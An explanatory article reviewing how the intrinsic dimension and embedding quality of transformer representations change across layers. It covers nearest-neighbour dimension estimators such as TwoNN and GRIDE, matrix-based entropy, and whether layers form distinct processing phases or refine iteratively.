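# Intrinsic dimension and embedding quality across transformer layers as evidence for processing phases

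## Two accounts of what happens between a transformer's first and last layer

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every piece of the text, and researchers can copy these vectors out of a running model and study their geometry. In many trained models, the intrinsic dimension of the vectors, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, rises with depth and then falls. Vectors from a middle layer also often work better than those from the last layer as general-purpose summaries of a text. Some researchers take these findings as evidence that the network works through distinct phases, while others hold that every layer makes a small correction toward the output. Which account is right matters for practical choices, such as which layers to prune,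 which to retrain for a new task and where to take text embeddings from.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token, called the token embedding, and passes these vectors through its layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examines five models, all with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

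Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is a token's vector before layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention block's update and $m_\ell$ is the MLP block's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers, unless one of them cancels it. The final vector is therefore the token embedding plus all the updates.

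A *representation*, or hidden state, is a token's vector in the residual stream after a given layer. In a causal model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Many studies therefore use that vector to represent the text.

Each layer adds its update to a running sum. When the update is small relative to that sum, the representations before and after it will look alike whatever the layer computed. The architecture would therefore produce much of the similarity between neighbouring layers anyway, which makes that similarity weaker evidence than it may seem.

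### Intrinsic dimension and embedding quality

Suppose a researcher runs ten thousand short texts through a model and keeps the last-token representation of each after layer 12. The result is a cloud of ten thousand points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The points do not fill that space, and far fewer than 4,096 numbers are enough to locate one within the cloud, much as two numbers can locate any spot on a crumpled sheet of paper. The cloud's *intrinsic dimension* (ID) is the number of independent directions needed to describe it locally. Cheng and colleagues used this design with 20-token sequences and estimated IDs on the order of ten. Repeating the estimate at every layer gives an *ID profile*, and the run of layers around its first high maximum is the *ID peak*.

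An embedding is a vector representing a whole text that simple procedures can use to classify texts, group them or rank them by relevance. A layer has high *embedding quality* when its vectors do well at such tasks without any retraining of the model. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tasks, and found that some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

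Intrinsic dimension and embedding quality are defined independently. Pure noise, for example, has a very high intrinsic dimension but is useless as a set of embeddings. If the two do change at the same depth, that is an empirical finding that needs an explanation.

### Iterative refinement and processing phases

The account known as iterative refinement is older than the transformer. It comes from work on residual networks, image classifiers that use the same additive design, and on their close relatives, highway networks. Researchers had found that they could delete almost any single layer from such a network with little loss of accuracy. That was hard to square with the textbook picture, in which each layer builds a new and more abstract representation out of the previous one, since a missing layer should then have ruined the input to the next. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016),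 in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a group of successive layers estimates the same features over and over. The first layer of the group gives a rough estimate and the rest improve it. If $A_i$ is the value toward which feature $i$ converges and $a_i^k$ its value after layer $k$, the proposal requires that

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

at every layer in the group: the errors average out to zero from the start. Refinement then shows up as a shrinking spread of the errors. In a 50-layer image classifier the average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, with some bias in the last, and the spread narrowed within each stage. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, restated the idea as layers moving the representation in a direction that lowers the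 loss, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) carried it over to language models.

The rival account divides the forward pass into runs of adjacent layers, each doing a different kind of work. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) states this account most explicitly, as a hypothesis of four stages. In "detokenization", the first layers join raw tokens into words and names. "Feature engineering" then builds up information about meaning and context, with little progress toward a prediction. "Prediction ensembling" begins about halfway through and turns those features into candidates for the next token. In "residual sharpening", the last layers suppress features that would make the choice less clear. Each stage has observable signatures, such as a change in the relative weight of attention and MLP blocks, so other researchers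 can check the scheme.

The two accounts are compatible, and Greff and colleagues had already combined them. They expected refinement within a stage and a jump in abstraction between stages. In their networks, the stage boundaries were part of the design, because the vectors change their number of dimensions where one stage gives way to the next. In a standard transformer, the vectors keep the same number of dimensions throughout, and the layers all have the same structure. Any stages it has must therefore arise during training, and researchers have to find the boundaries by measurement.

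### Three claims that the word "phase" can carry

Papers in this literature use "phase" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, applies "phase transition" to any qualitative shift and explicitly does not assume that such shifts are discontinuous. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that studies of layers differ in their unit of analysis, which may be the target of a probe (a small classifier trained on one layer's vectors), a similarity score between layers, a block of layers or a geometric quantity. Two papers that both report three phases may therefore have measured different things. It helps to separate three claims, here called the shape claim, the shared-work claim and the sharp-boundary claim.

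**The shape claim** is the weakest. It says that some quantity rises over some layers and falls over others. To establish it, a researcher has to compute the quantity at each layer and show that the rise and fall exceed the variation between samples of text. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one can then show whether the shape comes from learning.

A smooth curve with a hump meets this standard but no higher one, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the last-token representations start out varying in five directions, which reflect the identity of the last token, and end up varying in five unrelated directions, which reflect the likely continuation. Suppose also that each of 32 layers moves every point one thirty-second of the way along a straight line from its starting position to its final one. Halfway through, each point carries both sets of differences at half strength,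 so the cloud varies in ten directions. Near either end, one of the two sets is too faint, compared with the distances between neighbouring points, for an estimator to pick up. The estimated dimension therefore climbs smoothly from about five to about ten and comes back down, even though every layer is doing the same kind of refinement.

Boundaries drawn on such a curve also add little evidence for distinct phases. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) tracked how far the directions that carry information about the next token shift from each layer to the next. The similarity curve rises, levels off and descends in all eight models they studied. They smoothed it and used an algorithm to find one bend in each half of the network, which necessarily yields three phases. The share of positions at which the model's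 eventual prediction already ranked first grew continuously through all three. They also report other differences between the phases, such as much larger updates in the last one, but describe their evidence as correlational.

Similar curves can be used to support both accounts. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) finds a "three-phase" structure in layerwise cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. In GPT-2, similarity is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network and 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.930 in a model that fills in masked text over repeated passes, and interprets this as continuous refinement, with the first layer as an exception. The models and values differ, but in both cases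 similarity is low at the start and high afterwards.

**The shared-work claim** is that layers within a run do similar work, which differs from the work of layers outside it. Testing this requires comparing pairs of layers. If the work changes gradually, the similarity between two layers depends only on how far apart they are, and a chart of all pairs shows a band along the diagonal. If there are phases, the chart shows square blocks. Layers 8 and 14 might then be far more similar than layers 14 and 20, though both pairs are six layers apart. The masked-diffusion study found a diagonal band.

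That study compared representations, but in a residual network representations can stay similar even when the layers do different work. If possible, the comparison should cover what each layer contributes: which information becomes readable there, which blocks supply the update, or how removing or moving the layer changes the output. Lad and colleagues use this kind of evidence, and they say that the boundaries between their stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. Their claim is that the layers in a stage share a kind of work, which would hold even if no boundary were sharp.

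**The sharp-boundary claim** adds that the change is concentrated in a few layers. This is closest to what physicists mean by a phase transition. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) defines the term as an abrupt change in a system's large-scale behaviour, such as the jump in water's density at the boiling point. If change were spread evenly over 32 layers, any three adjacent layers would account for about 9% of it. With a sharp boundary, a handful of layers would account for most of it, with little change on either side. Several independent measures should also jump at the same place. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies this standard to training time rather than depth. Several statistics of the generated text shifted together around training steps 230 to 250, and the paper argues that no single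 statistic would have been as convincing.

A smooth curve averaged over many texts does not rule out a sharp boundary, because the jump may come at a different layer for each text. An all-or-nothing outcome can also make a gradual change look sudden. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) copied the vector from a sentiment question into the processing of a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters on offer, but past a transition in the middle layers it answered "positive" or "negative". They call this a clear phase transition. The intervention does show that the vector's role changes with depth, but because the answer must be one kind or the other, it can flip within a few layers even if the vector changes steadily.

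Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, come closer to meeting the full standard. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle. At about the same depth, the updates switch, on average, from cancelling parts of the residual stream to reinforcing it. The researchers used only ten mathematics problems in the main experiments, but repeated the experiments on other models. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities for the current token, which would make this one network an example of a sharp boundary followed by iterative refinement.

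### The claim under test

Cheng and colleagues (ICLR 2025) use the strongest language of anyone who argues from intrinsic dimension. They conclude that extracting information from the input "does not gradually refine representations, but rather undergoes a phase transition". They name three signs of the transition: the expansion in dimension, a similarity between the representations of different models, and a switch to abstract processing of language.

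These marks do not all support the same claim. The expansion by itself concerns only shape. The other two bear on shared work, since they concern what the layers hold and whether it differs from what other layers hold. Evidence for a sharp boundary would have to come from the edges of the peak, because the peak itself is broad, running from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20 in four of the five models. By the authors' convention, the peak ends at the first inflection point after the maximum and begins where the rising side reaches the same height. Any bell-shaped curve has two such points, including the one in the made-up case above. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors write more cautiously of an "approximate borderline" between layers that do poorly and layers that do fairly well on tests of linguistic information.

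They also suggest that once the high-dimensional layers have analysed the input, later layers may use the result to predict the next token, "possibly through a process of incremental refinement". They compare this division of labour to the one that Jastrzębski and colleagues found in image networks. So they reject the rival account, gradual refinement, only for the early and middle layers. Evidence that late layers make small corrections of one kind is compatible with their position, so a test of it has to look at the layers where the dimension rises.

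## How the dimension of a layer's representations is measured

Every ID profile depends on an estimator, which turns a layer's point cloud into one number. The three estimators most used on language models all rely on the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. Other studies report a different quantity, matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly the cloud spreads over the directions of the whole space.

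### Counting points in a growing ball

Suppose points lie evenly along a line, and draw a ball around one of them. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points inside. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by four, in a solid by eight, and in $d$ dimensions by $2^d$. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, write the general rule as

$$\frac{k}{n} \approx \rho\,\omega_d\, r^d$$

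Here $n$ is the size of the sample, $k$ the number of points within distance $r$, $\rho$ the density around the chosen point and $\omega_d$ the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. The exponent $d$ is the dimension of the surface on which the points lie, regardless of the number of coordinates in each vector. The count still grows fourfold on a crumpled sheet when $r$ doubles, provided the ball is small enough that the sheet is nearly flat inside it.

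One ball is not enough to determine $d$, because the density is unknown. Dividing the equations for two balls around the same point removes $n$, $\rho$ and $\omega_d$, leaving only counts, radii and $d$. The estimators fix the counts and measure the radii. For the count to double, the radius must grow by a factor of $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimensions, a point's successive neighbours therefore lie at almost the same distance from it.

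The density cancels only if it is the same in both balls, so all three estimators assume *local uniformity*, meaning that the points are evenly spread within the neighbourhood used for the estimate. The density may still differ between distant parts of the cloud.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, treated the points around a given point as a Poisson process, meaning that they fall independently and at a constant average rate per unit of volume. As a ball around the point expands, new points enter it at a rate that *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives, in the notation used above, as

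$$\lambda(r) = n\,\rho\,\omega_d\, d\, r^{d-1}$$

This is the expected count $n\rho\,\omega_d r^d$ differentiated with respect to $r$. The neighbour distances are the radii at which points entered, and the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the value of $d$ that makes those radii most probable. If $r_j$ is the distance from point $x$ to its $j$-th neighbour, the estimate is

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

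To estimate the dimension at a point, one divides the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour by the distance to each nearer one, averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal of the average. If the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimate is high.

The formula gives one estimate per point, and researchers have combined these in two ways. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani replied in a 2005 comment that the likelihood argument leads to averaging the inverses and then inverting the result. If the mean logarithm is 0.05 at one point and 0.10 at another, the local estimates are 20 and 10. Their average is 15, while the second method gives 13.3. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe the second method as the usual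 one.

### TwoNN

Density is less likely to be uniform across a larger neighbourhood, so Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) used only the two nearest neighbours of each point in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses one number per point, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to the first and second nearest neighbours.

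The derivation compares two volumes. The nearest neighbour marks the edge of a ball, and the second neighbour marks the outer edge of a shell around that ball. If the density is uniform, the volumes of the ball and the shell are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The ratio $R$ of shell to ball then exceeds any value $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)$, whatever the density. Because volume grows as radius to the power $d$, this ratio is also $R = \mu^d - 1$. Substituting gives the share of points whose distance ratio is at most $\mu$:

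$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

The only unknown is $d$. Rearranging the equation gives $-\log(1-F(\mu)) = d \log\mu$, so plotting $-\log(1-F(\mu))$ against $\log\mu$ gives a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, use each ratio's rank divided by the sample size as $F$, and fit the line.

The fit leaves out the largest 10% of ratios, because a few points with a very distant second neighbour can change the slope of the line. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimated dimension was 6.05 with every point and 22.16 without the top 10%. For a 14-dimensional cube, the omission made little difference, with estimates of 14.09 and 13.91.

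Maximum likelihood leads to a simpler formula, which is also the MLE with $k = 2$. In the form used by Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, it is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i}$$

The estimate is therefore the inverse of the average logarithm of the ratios. For example, if the last-token representations of four texts have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02 and 1.08, the logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020 and 0.077. Their mean is about 0.060, so $d$ is about 17. If the ratios were half as far above 1, at 1.025, 1.05, 1.01 and 1.04, the mean logarithm would fall to about 0.031. Changing the distances by a few per cent therefore roughly doubles the estimated dimension, to about 33.

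Four points are far too few for a reliable estimate. Denti and colleagues replace $n$ with $n-1$ to remove a bias in the formula, which lowers the first estimate from 17 to 12. With 10,000 points the correction is negligible, and the standard error is about 1% of $d$ if the model's assumptions hold. At the sample sizes common in this field, most of the risk therefore comes from those assumptions rather than from random error.

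### GRIDE

Because TwoNN uses such small neighbourhoods, slight noise in the data can dominate the estimate. Denti and colleagues generalised it to pairs of more distant neighbours. Their estimator, GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), can compare any two neighbours, but they recommend that one should have twice the rank of the other, such as the 16th and the 32nd. If $k$ is the rank of the farther one, the ratio is $\mu = r_k/r_{k/2}$, and under local uniformity its probability density is

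$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k/2-1}}{B(k/2,\,k/2)\;\mu^{(k-1)d+1}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard normalising factor. With $k = 2$ this reduces to the TwoNN distribution. No formula gives the best $d$ directly, but the log-likelihood has a single maximum, which a computer can easily find.

The ball that reaches the farther neighbour holds about twice as many points as the ball that reaches the nearer one, so the ratios of their radii cluster around $2^{1/d}$. A typical ratio of 1.042 implies a dimension of about 17. The ratios scatter less when $k$ is larger. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the likelihood curves for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10, and they overlap less as the nearer neighbour changes from the 1st to the 16th to the 256th. With a larger $k$, each point therefore gives more information about $d$, but the density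 has to be uniform over a larger region.

Papers label this scale differently. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) uses $k$ for the farther neighbour, as above. Cheng and colleagues use $k$ for the nearer neighbour, so their $k = 32$ corresponds to $k = 64$ here.

### Choosing the scale

The measured dimension of real data usually depends on the scale of measurement. Facco and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 points on a flat plane, with slight noise added along 20 further directions. The cloud looks two-dimensional when neighbours are much farther apart than the width of the noise, but at shorter distances the noise directions count as much as the plane's own two. Facco and colleagues varied the scale by thinning the sample, which leaves neighbours farther apart. The estimated dimension settled at 2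 with around 1,000 points and rose when more were included.

Researchers usually take the intrinsic dimension from a *plateau*, a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the plateau was at 13.4, in samples of 300 to 500 images. The full set would have given a higher estimate because of noise.

Thinning discards data, which GRIDE avoids by using more distant neighbours. Denti and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,000 noisy points along a spiral in three-dimensional space. A single parameter determines a point's position on the spiral, so the true dimension is 1.

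| Estimator | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, 0.1% of the points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE, 2nd and 4th neighbours | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| GRIDE, 100th and 200th neighbours | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE, 250th and 500th neighbours | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| GRIDE, 750th and 1,500th neighbours | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

The confidence intervals assume that the model holds at the chosen scale. With the 100th and 200th neighbours, the interval is very narrow but far from the true value. The estimates in the first and third rows agree closely, so a researcher who tried only small neighbourhoods might have taken 3 for a plateau. The estimate is stable at that scale because the noise fills all three dimensions of the space.

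Di Noia and colleagues note that at large scales, curvature and topology can make the dimension look too high. On a spiral, for example, a ball wide enough to reach the next turn includes points from both turns, so the count grows with its radius as it would on a surface. The finite size of the sample has the opposite effect. In a test on uniformly filled cubes, Denti and colleagues saw the estimates fall toward 1 as the neighbourhoods approached the size of the whole sample. A useful plateau must lie between the scales where noise dominates and those where these distortions do, and some datasets may not have one.

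Studies of language models handle the choice in several ways:

- Cheng and colleagues varied $k$ for every combination of model, corpus and layer and picked a plateau by eye. They report that their estimates are robust to changes in scale.
- *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also looked for a plateau, and lists the selected scales by model and training checkpoint.
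- Schulte and Rügamer averaged six scales, from the 1st and 2nd neighbours to the 32nd and 64th.
- Osman and colleagues reported six scales separately, with the farther neighbour ranging from the 16th to the 512th.

Absolute values from different papers are therefore hard to compare. If the scale $k$ is chosen separately for each layer, a small bump in the ID profile could come from a change in $k$. A profile that keeps its shape at several fixed scales is more convincing.

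Di Noia and colleagues propose to automate the choice by enlarging each point's neighbourhood until a statistical test detects a change in density. The test uses $d$ to compute volumes, so the procedure starts from the TwoNN estimate and alternates between resizing the neighbourhoods and re-estimating $d$ until the estimate stops changing. The user must still judge how much variation to treat as noise when setting the test's threshold.

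### Why high dimensions come out too low

The counting rule also implies that these estimators fail in high dimensions. Suppose $n = 10{,}000$ points evenly fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. The nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is roughly $n^{-1/d}$ away, which is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.40 in ten and 0.91 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the smallest neighbourhood that contains another point is almost as wide as the whole ball, so it is no longer local in any useful sense.

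This error usually makes the estimate too low. Around most points, a ball of that size extends beyond the edge of the cloud, where there are no points to count, so the count grows more slowly than $r^d$. Collecting more data helps very little, because bringing the nearest neighbour in to a distance of 0.1 would take about $10^d$ points, or ten billion in ten dimensions. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) also note this exponential growth in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, the preprint of the GRIDE paper, and advise treating estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds.

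The published version reports tests of GRIDE on cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions, with samples deliberately limited to 10,000 points each to make the bias visible. The estimates fell further below the true dimension as the neighbourhoods grew, so enlarging the neighbourhoods, the usual remedy for noise, makes this bias worse. The dimensions and sample size are close to those in Cheng and colleagues' work. Schulte and Rügamer ran TwoNN and the MLE on data of much higher known dimension and found that the shortfall grew drastically.

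Underestimation alone does not necessarily create a false peak. If the bias depended only on the true dimension and grew with it, it would flatten a real peak without changing the order of the layers. Schulte and Rügamer agree that comparisons between layers would be meaningful if the bias were consistent, but they argue that it is not, citing a theorem that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

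### Matrix-based entropy and effective rank

Nearest-neighbour estimators describe small regions of the cloud. Matrix-based entropy describes the cloud as a whole. The calculation starts from a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$ with one row per point. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix $\mathbf{K} = \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{Z}^\top$, which holds the inner product of every pair of points. The eigenvalues of $\mathbf{K}$ measure how much of the cloud's total spread lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and *Layer by Layer* defines the entropy of order $\alpha$ as

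$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

The paper mostly uses the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is the Shannon entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. This entropy is low when most of the spread lies along a few directions and high when it is distributed across many.

The exponential of this entropy, called the *effective rank*, is easier to interpret because it works as an effective number of directions. If four directions each have a share of 0.25, the entropy is $\log 4$ and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 and the effective rank is about 1.2, although the cloud still extends in four directions. Computing the shares from singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues, instead of from the eigenvalues themselves raises the second cloud's effective rank to about 2.2.

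Setting $\alpha = 2$ and taking the exponential gives the *participation ratio*:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. It gives less weight to small shares than the Shannon version does, so the lopsided cloud scores 1.06. Chun and colleagues also subtract the mean vector first, whereas the formula in *Layer by Layer* does not. Without this step, a large component common to all the vectors counts as one dominant direction and lowers the entropy, even if the points differ from one another in many ways.

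Effective rank and intrinsic dimension can differ for the same cloud, and one can rise while the other falls. A thin curve that winds through fifty directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its effective rank can be close to 50. The cloud with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an effective rank of about 1.2, but TwoNN will return about 4 if the sample is dense enough for neighbours to lie closer together than the cloud's thinnest side. Stretching a cloud along one direction lowers its entropy, and therefore its effective rank, but doesn't change its intrinsic dimension at a small enough scale.

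### Which vectors make up the cloud

Before applying any of these measures, a researcher has to decide what counts as a point. The main options in this literature are these:

| Study | One point | The cloud | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | last-token representation of a 20-token text | 10,000 texts | GRIDE |
| Osman and colleagues | last-token representation of a passage cut off at a chosen noun | 10,000 passages | GRIDE |
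| *Layer by Layer*, "prompt entropy" | representation of one token | all tokens of one text | matrix-based entropy |
| *Layer by Layer*, "dataset entropy" | average over the tokens of a text | one point per text | matrix-based entropy |

Intrinsic dimension can be measured on a cloud with one vector per text, which shows how a layer separates different texts, or on a cloud of all the token vectors from a single text, which shows how the layer separates positions within it. A layer could push texts apart while making the tokens within each text more alike, which may partly explain why reports conflict on whether representations expand or compress at mid-depth.

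A text can be represented by its last token's vector or by the average of all its tokens' vectors. The last token's vector can draw on the whole text, but it also reflects which token comes last. Cheng and colleagues did not require their sequences to end where a sentence ends, so the last token may be a comma, an article or part of a word. Osman and colleagues show that the number of distinct final words in a sample can change the dimension estimate considerably. Averaging reduces the last token's influence, but it includes early tokens, whose vectors reflect only the first few words.

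**Sample size.** For nearest-neighbour estimators, the number of texts helps to set the scale. Doubling the sample at a fixed $k$ shrinks the neighbour distances by 29% in two dimensions but by only 7% in ten. The same $k$ and the same number of texts can therefore correspond to different relative scales in different layers. Measures of global spread have a more direct problem with small samples. Chun and colleagues find that, for a sample of $P$ inputs and $Q$ features, the usual estimate $\gamma_{\text{naive}}$ of the participation ratio follows approximately

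$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the true value and all three quantities are large. If the true value is 100 and the vectors have 4,096 entries, 10,000 texts give an estimate of about 97, while 100 texts give about 49. Chun and colleagues also derive a corrected estimator, which leaves out the terms in the calculation that pair an input or a feature with itself.

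Repeating the measurement on separate samples does not reveal biases of this kind. Cheng and colleagues used five partitions of each corpus, and Osman and colleagues used four for each condition. The spread between partitions shows how much an estimate depends on the texts sampled, but partitions of the same size all give estimates with the same bias.

**Text length.** Cheng and colleagues repeated part of their work with the models Pythia and OPT on 128-token sequences from the Pile corpus and obtained very similar results. Length matters more when the cloud consists of the tokens of one text. A matrix with $N$ rows has at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the effective rank of a 20-token text cannot exceed 20. Prompt entropies are comparable across layers for the same text, but comparisons between texts of different lengths must correct for this limit.

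## How estimated dimension changes with depth in trained models

The hump in dimension was first found in image classifiers. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) studied convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and found that the ID rose over the early layers and fell over the later ones. At the output it was between 13 and 24, and this value correlated with the classifier's accuracy. The vectors in those networks change length from layer to layer, typically between about 10,000 and 1,000,000 numbers, so the architecture could have caused some of the rise and fall. A transformer's vectors have the same length in every layer, so changes in length can't explain a hump there.

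### Proteins and images

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, made the same measurement on two families of transformers. The ESM-2 models read a protein as a string of amino acids and learn to fill in masked ones. The image GPT models read an image as a string of colour codes and learn to predict the next one. For each of 25,299 proteins and 90,000 images, the researchers averaged the token vectors at a given layer into a single point. They then applied TwoNN to a quarter of the points, a sample size at which the estimates depended less on scale.

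| Model | Parameters | Layers | Vector length | ID at first peak | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 12 | 480 | about 20 | plateau at 5 to 7, then a rise |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 33 | 1,280 | about 25 | plateau at 5 to 7, then a rise |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 36 | 2,560 | about 32 | plateau at 5 to 7, then a rise |
| Image GPT | 76 million | 24 | 512 | about 25 | a fall, with no second peak |
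| Image GPT | 455 million | 36 | 1,024 | 28 | a fall to 22, then a shallow second peak |
| Image GPT | 1.4 billion | 48 | 1,536 | 32 | a fall to 22, then a shallow second peak |

In the protein models, the peak takes up roughly the first third of the layers. The ID then drops quickly, stays low for more than half of the network, and climbs back toward its starting value at the end. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final climb to the training task, because the last layers have to recover individual amino acids. The plateau is at the same level in all three models, although their vectors differ in length by more than a factor of five. An earlier analysis, which compared aligned protein sequences without using a neural network, found an ID of 6 to 12. The level of the plateau may therefore depend more on how proteins vary than on how the network works. The peak, however, is higher in larger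 models in both families.

Four other protein models, with different designs and training sets, showed the same sequence of peak, plateau and final rise. In the largest image GPT, taking the vectors from a different point inside each layer left the profile nearly unchanged.

The researchers also followed one model of each family through training. The large image GPT's profile was flat before training. Its first peak appeared early, and the dip after it and the second peak became more pronounced later. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, the early peak had formed by step 10,000, while the rest of the curve still looked like that of an untrained network. The plateau fell to its low level mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Training therefore produces the expansion and the contraction at least partly separately. This is some evidence against explaining the hump by one steady drift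 from input to output, because the rise and fall occur together in the hypothetical straight-line drift described earlier.

### Five language models

Cheng and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of language models. They tested five models from different developers (OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B), each with 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. The texts came from Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia text) and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, code, books and papers). They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each corpus, enough for five samples of 10,000, and applied GRIDE to the last-token representations.

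The estimated dimension was of the order of ten in every model. Four of the five models had a broad peak from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20. OPT's peak was narrower and came much later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the output, which could be an artefact of the measurement. This second peak was lower than the first except in OLMo, where they were equally high. Cheng and colleagues analysed only the first peak.

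The profile had the same general shape on all three corpora, and the peak began at nearly the same layer. In every model, the peak was lowest on Bookcorpus. The researchers suggest that its text, which consists entirely of lower-case novels, is the least similar to the models' training data.

The hump is unlikely to be an artefact of scale. The researchers examined several layers at many values of $k$, then used one value, usually 32, for all the layers of a given model and corpus. The rise and fall therefore cannot come from a change in neighbourhood size between layers. Halving or doubling $k$ changed the estimates very little and preserved the shape of the curves.

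### Shuffled text, training and model size

Three further comparisons test whether the hump comes from learning and from the content of the text.

Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each corpus and then cut the result into 20-token sequences. This preserved the token frequencies but removed the grammar and meaning. On these sequences, the ID stayed low at every layer, and in the middle layers it was lower than on ordinary text. The paper's introduction describes the peak as "significantly reduced" on shuffled text, which is more careful than a later passage that calls it absent.

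The trained weights alone do not produce the full hump, because both conditions used the same weights. The mix of final tokens does not produce it either, because shuffling leaves their frequencies unchanged on average.

The comparison is flawed because $k$ differed between the two conditions for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and corpus, by as much as a factor of four. However, $k$ was larger for the shuffled text in six of these cases and smaller in the other six. For Pythia and OPT on Bookcorpus, $k$ was the same in both conditions, and the researchers report that even the low Bookcorpus peaks were well above the shuffled ones. The choice of $k$ is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

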